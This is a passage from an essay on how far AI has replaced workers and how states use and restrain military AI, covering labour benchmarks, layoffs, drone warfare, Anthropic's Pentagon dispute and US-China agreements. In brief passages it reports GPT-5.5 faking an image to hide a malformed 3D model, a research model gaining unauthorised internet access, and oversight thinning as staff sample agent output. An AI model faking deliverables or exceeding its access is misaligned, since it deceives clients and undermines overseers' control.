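The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language used also mattered. In one scenario, a country with nuclear weapons was already winning against an opponent that had none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in either language, in a game whose rules made a strike the surest way to win. Telling Claude to do all its reasoning in English raised its rate from 40% to 93%. If one line of instructions can change a model's behaviour this much, a government that wanted a more restrained adviser might easily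 get one, but it would be unwise to rely on that restraint in a real crisis.

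## How far firms have replaced people so far

Firms have had several years to replace people with AI. By December 2026, AI could finish a large share of some kinds of paid work on its own, and its abilities were growing fast. Yet most people still had their jobs, and it is hard to find a firm that failed because it kept its staff.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do a whole piece of paid computer work. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis, and took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept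 it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic, with agents leaving 36% of deliverables incomplete and corrupting files in 18%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

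Some of the increase comes from better equipment. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. A firm replacing a freelancer would presumably provide these too, so the later results are probably a better guide to what AI can do in practice.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, which probably makes AI look better than it is. But it also leaves out most content writing, because AI could already do much of it. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

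The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets two thirds of the requirements may still save someone a lot of time, but an employee has to finish it.

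### What an AI freelancer costs

The professionals charged an average of $633 per project in the index, with a median of $200. The agents of 2025 cost an average of $2.34 per attempt, but the two prices aren't directly comparable because nearly all the agents' attempts failed.

Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a professional only if it fails. Let *c* be the cost of the attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance of success and *H* the professional's price. The client expects to pay:

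*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*

This is less than *H* only if *c* + *v* is less than *pH*. The table shows the most a client could sensibly spend on an attempt and a check if AI were equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects.

| Best agent | Automation rate | Limit for an average project ($633) | Limit for a median project ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
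| November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, though most attempts finished below that. At a success rate of 15.8%, spending the full $150 would not have been worthwhile. At 41.3%, it would be worthwhile on an average project but not on a median one. These comparisons assume that AI succeeds equally often on all projects, which seems fairly reasonable because the Center found that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer.

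AI's price advantage here is much smaller than the roughly thirtyfold difference in Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, where the AI did reliably useful work. If the AI fails more than half the time, most of a project's cost is still the professional who has to be available when it does. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise think that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. That may change, since Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per unit of text than the previous version and succeeds more than twice as often.

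### Jobs and layoffs

The loss of 6,000 American jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, was not a sign of mass displacement. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that government employment fell by 12,000, so private employers added about 6,000 jobs. Unemployment fell to 4%, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker pointed out that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which is probably enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation could also explain weak hiring.

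Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that firms never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. As of June, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

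The count could also be too high, since a company with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although the models had improved by then. Companies' stated reasons are therefore a poor measure of what AI can do.

Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention such investment as a possible way out of their layoff trap. But the construction jobs end when a data centre is finished, while the AI running in it can go on replacing people for years. A laid-off graphic designer in New York is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

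The damage is easier to see in particular occupations. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that used more AI also tended to have slower job growth and higher unemployment. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October memo in which Goldman saw effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

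### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing people is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records to compare employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks for them, and were small or absent where they used it to help them work. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, a study from the same Stanford laboratory put the shortfall for young workers at about 19%.

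Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers whether or not AI could write code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the firm can't explain their result. A firm might still have stopped hiring beginners for reasons other than AI, for instance because borrowing had become more expensive and beginners take longer to become useful.

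By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1% in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The study combined surveys about chatbots with official records of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. The two results could both be right if firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, since most people who already have jobs would then notice no change.

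Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people displaced from jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. So AI may keep young people out of an occupation and also make it harder for older workers who lose their jobs to return to it.

### Why more code may not mean much more software

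Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, and their output is easy to count. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic began producing more code per person as AI agents spread through the company. But customers buy finished software, and writing code is only part of producing it.

Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work needed for a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and persuading colleagues. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the time per release falls to this fraction of what it was:

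0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7

The team can then finish 43% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only 67% more. The remaining human work limits the gain, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The people who do that work become more valuable until AI can do it too.

Demand may be another limit, because customers can use only so much more software. A firm might still need AI to keep rivals from taking its customers. In that case, competition would push all firms to adopt AI even if none sold more.

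### Whether rivalry is behind it

The competitive argument requires firms that keep people to lose to firms that don't, as well as AI that can do people's jobs. Good evidence on this is scarce, and most of it concerns an earlier kind of AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, compared American firms by how many AI specialists they employed between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested more in AI grew faster, mostly by developing new products, and firms that were already large benefited most. We would expect this if AI helped firms take customers from their rivals. But the firms that invested in AI also hired more people overall, so they didn't grow by cutting staff.

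Competition also doesn't seem to be forcing every firm to adopt AI quickly. Goldman's tracker shows that 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, and growth had slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. Many of the rest, such as hairdressers and roofing companies, probably have little use for it yet. In computing and publishing, where AI is most useful, more than 60% of workplaces used it. Total adoption was also 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so they may feel more pressure than they expected.

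Rivalry is easier to see among freelancers, who have no employer to protect them. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get the work, while the hourly rate became more useful. If clients think AI can make up for a freelancer's lack of skill, they have less reason to pay for skill. The wage models predict a stronger version of this, in which people eventually compete on price with a machine that keeps getting cheaper.

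Demand has also moved to new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit from the idea that freelancers and AI work well together, but the finding is plausible, because people who can work with the machines are often in short supply in the early stages of automation.

### Tasks and decisions

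Firms could automate most tasks and leave the decisions to people, and something like this seems to be happening. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the uses of AI the report covers, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The skills they needed did not change in any consistent way.

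Supervision can become a formality, however. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the AI it uses and has reorganised its work around that AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees also closed more sales and processed more contracts, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Human attention had become the main limit on what the agents could do.

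Even employees outside technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if the agents doubled their output again. Employees built tools to monitor the agents, and managers began hiring for judgement and independence. People choose the goals and can stop the work, but they see only a sample of it, which is the looser kind of control that the experiments on human oversight didn't test.

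Firms cannot yet easily leave the checking of AI work to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed. Someone had to open the model to catch this. A firm that had dismissed all its architects might not discover such a flaw until construction began.

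Competition could still weaken the checks that remain. In an August 2026 paper that EconoTimes also describes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who must constantly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention and may lose the skills they need to judge those actions. The radiologists who rejected fewer and fewer of their AI's findings may have been an early example of lapsing attention, although trusting the AI was often right. If people also lose their skills, a firm could eventually be unable to bring them back in practice, even if it kept the right to do so.

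### What sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities improve fast, because people and organisations change slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories' productivity until owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Goldman's adoption figures give this some support, because three quarters of American workplaces didn't use AI four years after ChatGPT's release. But AI may need less redesign than electric motors did, since a firm that can send an AI the same brief it would have sent a freelancer has very little to reorganise.

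Organisations also have slack. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. This gives workers some protection, but only while the firm can afford it. A new firm that employs almost nobody doesn't have to retrain its managers or negotiate with a union. If such firms became good enough to take customers from established ones, people could lose their jobs because the established firms closed, and those firms' slowness to change would only make them close sooner. This is the sudden displacement that Imas and colleagues describe.

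Recessions could similarly speed up replacement. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman says AI could displace one in 11 American workers, or about 15 million people, which is more than 70 times the layoffs companies have attributed to AI so far. Many of those displaced would find other work, so this is not a forecast of 9% extra unemployment.

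Other experts disagree even about whether AI will increase or reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 19% expected more. Among the American public, 64% expected fewer. The survey predates most of the progress described above. These answers also cover only the number of jobs, whereas the wage models suggest that people could keep their jobs while their pay and their share of national income fell.

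The employment figures for 2026 are reassuring about the next few months, but they are weak evidence about an economy in which AI does most work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can hold up until machines do most tasks, so both optimists and pessimists should expect low unemployment at this stage. We also can't infer from the figures what firms would do with an AI that succeeded on 95% of projects. Firms could then stop keeping a professional in reserve, and the savings would be much larger than they are at 41%.

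Wages should give an earlier warning than unemployment, as they do in the model by Imas and colleagues. Wage growth slowed in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *November jobs report* (2026), but one month's figure could have many causes. The next recession will be a better test, because firms will cut staff and then, when demand recovers, choose between hiring people again and buying more computing power.

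## How states have used and restrained AI so far

A firm that keeps too many people in work that machines do better can go out of business, and a state that does the same might lose a war. The competitive argument relies heavily on the fear of losing a war. If a modest lead in AI would let one country overrun another, no government could safely keep people in those jobs. Governments have more choice if the lead would only make the leader's wars somewhat cheaper.

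### What a small edge is worth in war

The most obvious gain is speed. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in a minute. Suppose 100 drones attack together from that distance, and the defenders' rules require a person to approve each shot, which takes ten seconds. The defenders need 17 people ready at that spot, or some of the drones will get through. One person could instead approve the whole engagement in ten seconds, but software would then choose the individual targets.

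AI also lets an army grow without recruiting, and numbers can matter more than quality. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. A side's strength is then:

effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

If both sides have 1,000 drones and one side's are 20% more effective, that side destroys the other and has about 408 drones left. But the losing side could have matched it with about 1,095 drones. A small edge in quality can therefore decide a battle, but an enemy that builds slightly more drones can cancel it. Real armies spread out and hide, so numbers matter less than this calculation assumes.

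Soldiers are hard to replace because each one takes about twenty years to grow up and some months to train. Each death also somewhat reduces public support for the government. An army can replace a small drone for a few hundred dollars and copy its software for almost nothing. A government that fought mainly with machines would need less consent from its people to start or continue a war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI to change what makes a country powerful. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but that AI agents turn capital into labour. They therefore expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it. This part of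 the argument works well for mildly superhuman AI, since it only requires AI that can do the work of many competent people.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by suddenly destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI had located every enemy submarine and mobile launcher. A strategic monopoly is close to a decisive strategic advantage. But they expect such weapons to come from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI slightly better than today's weapons engineers might eventually invent some of them, but rivals with similar AI would probably have time to respond.

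### Why the edge may not be decisive

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) is sceptical that even AGI would bring easy victories, partly because armies deliberately make themselves unpredictable. If an attacker chooses between two mountain passes by tossing a coin, a perfectly intelligent defender who can guard only one will still guess wrong half the time. Clever plans also involve luck. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and if French and British generals had realised sooner, they might have encircled the attackers. An AGI could have identified the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

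Speed also gives an army only a limited advantage. Any weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, and modern armies can destroy most things they can find. An army that relied on AI would have to replace its drones and sensors constantly, so its factories would limit how well it could fight. Even a very skilled attacker would struggle to hack computers that aren't connected to a network. Conquest also doesn't guarantee control, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan despite having far more firepower than it needed.

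Weisiger mostly responds to the claim that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the others. The competitive argument depends only on the weaker claim that a country can't refuse AI for decades, and he concedes much of that. He expects armies that use AI well to gain a growing advantage over those that don't. His point about supply also supports the competitive argument when a war is long. If victory depends on replacing equipment, the country with the larger economy has an advantage, and a country that had discriminated heavily against AI might have a much smaller economy.

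However, Weisiger thinks advanced AI would also help defenders, by making well-supplied positions even harder to take. A country might then survive with weaker AI than its neighbour's, as long as it used some.

### What nuclear weapons change

Suppose that a country has 200 nuclear missiles on separate launchers, and that an enemy's AI is so good at finding them that each launcher has only a 1% chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is:

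1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

The attacker would need a 99.65% chance of destroying each launcher to have even odds of destroying them all, assuming each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the country's command system might disable all of them at once, but the attacker couldn't rehearse it and would lose cities if it failed. Weisiger thinks it almost impossible that rational leaders would take such a risk. A mild edge in AI seems unlikely to change their minds.

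Nuclear weapons mainly protect a state's survival and do not deter every smaller attack. Ukraine, which has none, invaded part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025 it used 117 drones, hidden in lorries, to attack bombers at Russian air bases, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI could therefore lose allies, markets and distant wars, but it could probably keep people in most jobs for a long time without being conquered. This weakens the premise that no state can resist replacing people with AI, especially for the United States and China, which have the most influence on the race. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest would need a protector or a good defence.

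A country that is falling behind might also sabotage the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state seems about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can hack its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat deters every state from seeking dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. A cautious state could then protect itself without copying a reckless one. But this deterrence would work better against a sudden bid for superintelligence than against gradual automation, because no single year's growth in a rival's robot factories would seem worth a war.

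### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that attacking is one of the first military jobs machines take over. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, at roughly $600 each. Ukrainian officials attributed 70% or more of casualties at the front to drones that year. Pilots steered the drones by video in most of these attacks, so most were not autonomous.

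Autonomy has spread mainly because of jamming. A drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, where the enemy's jammers are strongest. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target and software follows it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attacker would then need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. At $600 per drone, that would cut the cost of a hit from between $3,000 and $6,000 to less than $900.

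This is a very large gain for quite simple software, but it does not come from replacing human judgement. Both armies also got around jamming while keeping the pilot in control, by connecting the drone to its operator with a long, thin fibre-optic cable. The cable adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range, but it shows that engineers can sometimes reduce the disadvantages of keeping a person involved.

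In 2025, people still chose nearly all the targets, planned missions, repaired and launched the drones, and held ground. Cheap software can confuse a tank with a decoy, and it has particular trouble telling friend from enemy when both sides use the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Robots carried supplies, evacuated wounded soldiers and occasionally attacked trenches without infantry beside them, but they got stuck, broke down and needed crews nearby.

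Ukraine also still badly needed soldiers. It lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in 2025 it offered large bonuses to volunteers aged 18 to 24. Millions of drones had changed what soldiers did but had not replaced them, so the government still depended on its people's willingness to fight.

### The American rule on human judgement

The United States does not forbid autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive, rewritten in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can mean deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

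Human supervision is not always an effective check on such systems. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Crews were supervising the missiles, but they had seconds to decide and tended to trust the computer. The radiologists who gradually stopped questioning their AI did so even though they had far more time to decide.

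In December 2024 Congress declared in law that AI must not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required annual reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable, like ammunition, and let lower-ranking officers buy them. In January 2026 he ordered the department to make its AI contracts permit any lawful use. None of these steps changed the standard of human judgement, but Hegseth's orders made it easier to buy autonomous systems and harder for suppliers to impose their own standards.

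### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic soon objected to the new contract terms. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and according to DW it was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

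When the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label restricted military contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. Judge Rita Lin paused both measures in March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that she wrote that the government usually reserves the label for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists. She suggested that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

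The department had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful and, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), violated the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

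Anthropic's direct loss was small. In February 2026 it reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion, so the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 1.5% of one year's revenue. The indirect loss could have been far larger, because contractors and other agencies also buy AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the company told the court the ban could cost it billions in revenue.

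The refusal probably did little to limit the military's use of AI. Within hours of the government's action, OpenAI announced an agreement to work on the department's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, but the agreement allowed all lawful uses. By June the department had completed roughly two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. This is the outcome to expect under the competitive argument when one supplier holds back and others can do the same work.

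But the larger threat to Anthropic came from its own government rather than from rivalry, because the government used its legal powers against the company. If the department had simply bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have lost only a contract. There is also a reasonable case that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how an army uses what it buys. If governments do decide, limits on autonomous weapons will have to come from law or from agreements between states.

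### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made one fairly clear commitment about AI and weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Edge Singapore. Both countries therefore gave up very little by agreeing.

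Trump and Xi went further on communication in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced both. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists both, and adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An incident channel can prevent a war that starts by accident, such as one in which a country mistakes a malfunctioning drone for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

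After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most ambitious claim, saying they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's published version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

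Even if both countries keep the agreement, it may restrain them only slightly. A general can spend an hour approving a week-long operation and lose almost nothing by the delay. If the operation involves 10,000 drone strikes, software could choose every target without breaking Bessent's rule. The rule is easy to accept because it applies where human delay does little military harm. Keeping a ban on autonomous targeting would put a military at a much greater disadvantage. The ban would also be very hard to check, since a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program picked its target.

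However, rulers have a selfish reason to keep the final decision. Neither Trump nor Xi would want a machine to start a war without his approval, whether or not he trusts the other. This supports Davidson's view that leaders will not casually give up their own power, but their self-interest does not protect the soldiers and officials below them.

The rivalry continued despite the talks. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

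### Pauses and plans for a slower race

Some AI companies have slowed down without an agreement. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

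Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's work. The company was still one of the leading developers in December. Its case shows that a company in a close race can stop for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, and that it may choose to stop when it worries about losing control of its own models. The case is weak evidence that companies would accept a longer stop, or one that mainly benefited other people. The pauses did not slow the replacement of workers by models already on sale.

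A longer delay is only a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the most advanced laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also let the government block risky training and make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

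According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Established laboratories could afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor. But a rule that applied only to the most advanced models would exempt most small companies, and the wait would hold back the leaders most.

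Foreign competition is probably the more serious objection. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts the American lead in the most advanced models at months, not years. If the lead were six months and American laboratories lost two to three months on each new generation, China would catch up after two or three generations unless it also slowed down. Catching up might take longer, because the laboratories could use the wait for other work. China might also accept a similar delay if it feared losing control of its models. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that restraint would work without governments, and write that voluntary pauses by industry can't change the race.

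On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office proposed a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But the compact does not exist yet, and two rivals could sign a promise of human oversight while interpreting it as loosely as the American directive allows.

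These measures all aim to stop AI from escaping control, starting wars or developing too fast. None would require firms to keep human workers, or states to keep supporting people they no longer need. Slower progress would give a country more time to write such rules, which may be the main way it would help with displacement.

### Public resistance

Voters and workers may be less patient than governments. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual catastrophe, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. In these accounts, each harm makes the next one worse and hardly anything counteracts them. Jedlička expects people to notice the harms, blame somebody and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of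 the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were.

He imagines a society split between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and opponents who have lost jobs or independence to it. The outcome could differ by country. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock, while China's government might control both the technology and the public's complaints. He also argues that fear of advanced AI could change politics before advanced AI arrives, a change he calls a "social singularity". If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their response might then prevent it from coming true.

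Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose leverage as states stop needing them, which partly answers Jedlička's criticism. Jedlička accepts that a government might crush a revolt and so strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the machine-breakers achieved little directly. His criticism is strongest if people resist early, while they can still vote, strike and refuse to fight. It is therefore crucial whether people resist before they lose this leverage, and the gradual accounts don't settle that.

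Americans had an early chance to resist on November 3, 2026, when local ballots included measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 that would restrict construction in 10 states, according to Political Wire. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. This supports Jedlička's claim that people won't simply watch. Unemployment was low at the time, and most people had not yet lost anything to AI at work.

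However, opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B. These are local problems, and a company can deal with them by building its own power supply or moving elsewhere. A town that rejects a data centre does not keep AI out of its offices, since the software can run a thousand miles away. To slow automation, voters would have to win at the state or national level, or restrict the use of AI as well as data centres.

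Whether a country could sustain such resistance depends on how far behind its rivals it would fall. Suppose that computing capacity doubles every year in two rival countries, but public resistance keeps one of them a sixth below where it would otherwise be. That country will stay about three months behind its rival. If resistance instead makes its capacity double only every two years, it will have an eighth of its rival's capacity after six years. The local votes of 2026 look much more like the first case, because companies can still build in most of the country.

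Public resistance to a technology has survived foreign competition before, when the loss from forgoing the technology was modest. European farmers have grown very few genetically modified crops since the 1990s, while American farmers now plant them in more than 90% of their maize and soybean fields. Europe's farms did not collapse, partly because tariffs and subsidies protect them. AI affects almost every industry at once, so protecting all of them would cost far more. A government could reduce the danger of restricting AI by exempting its army, but a smaller economy would still leave less money for the army.

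Resistance to automation could also appear in both the United States and China. Chinese workers would lose their jobs to cheap AI just as American workers would, and China's government worries about unrest. If both countries slowed automation for domestic reasons, neither would fall behind, and they wouldn't need a treaty. But China's government can silence opponents more easily than the American government, so the pressure to slow down may be weaker there.
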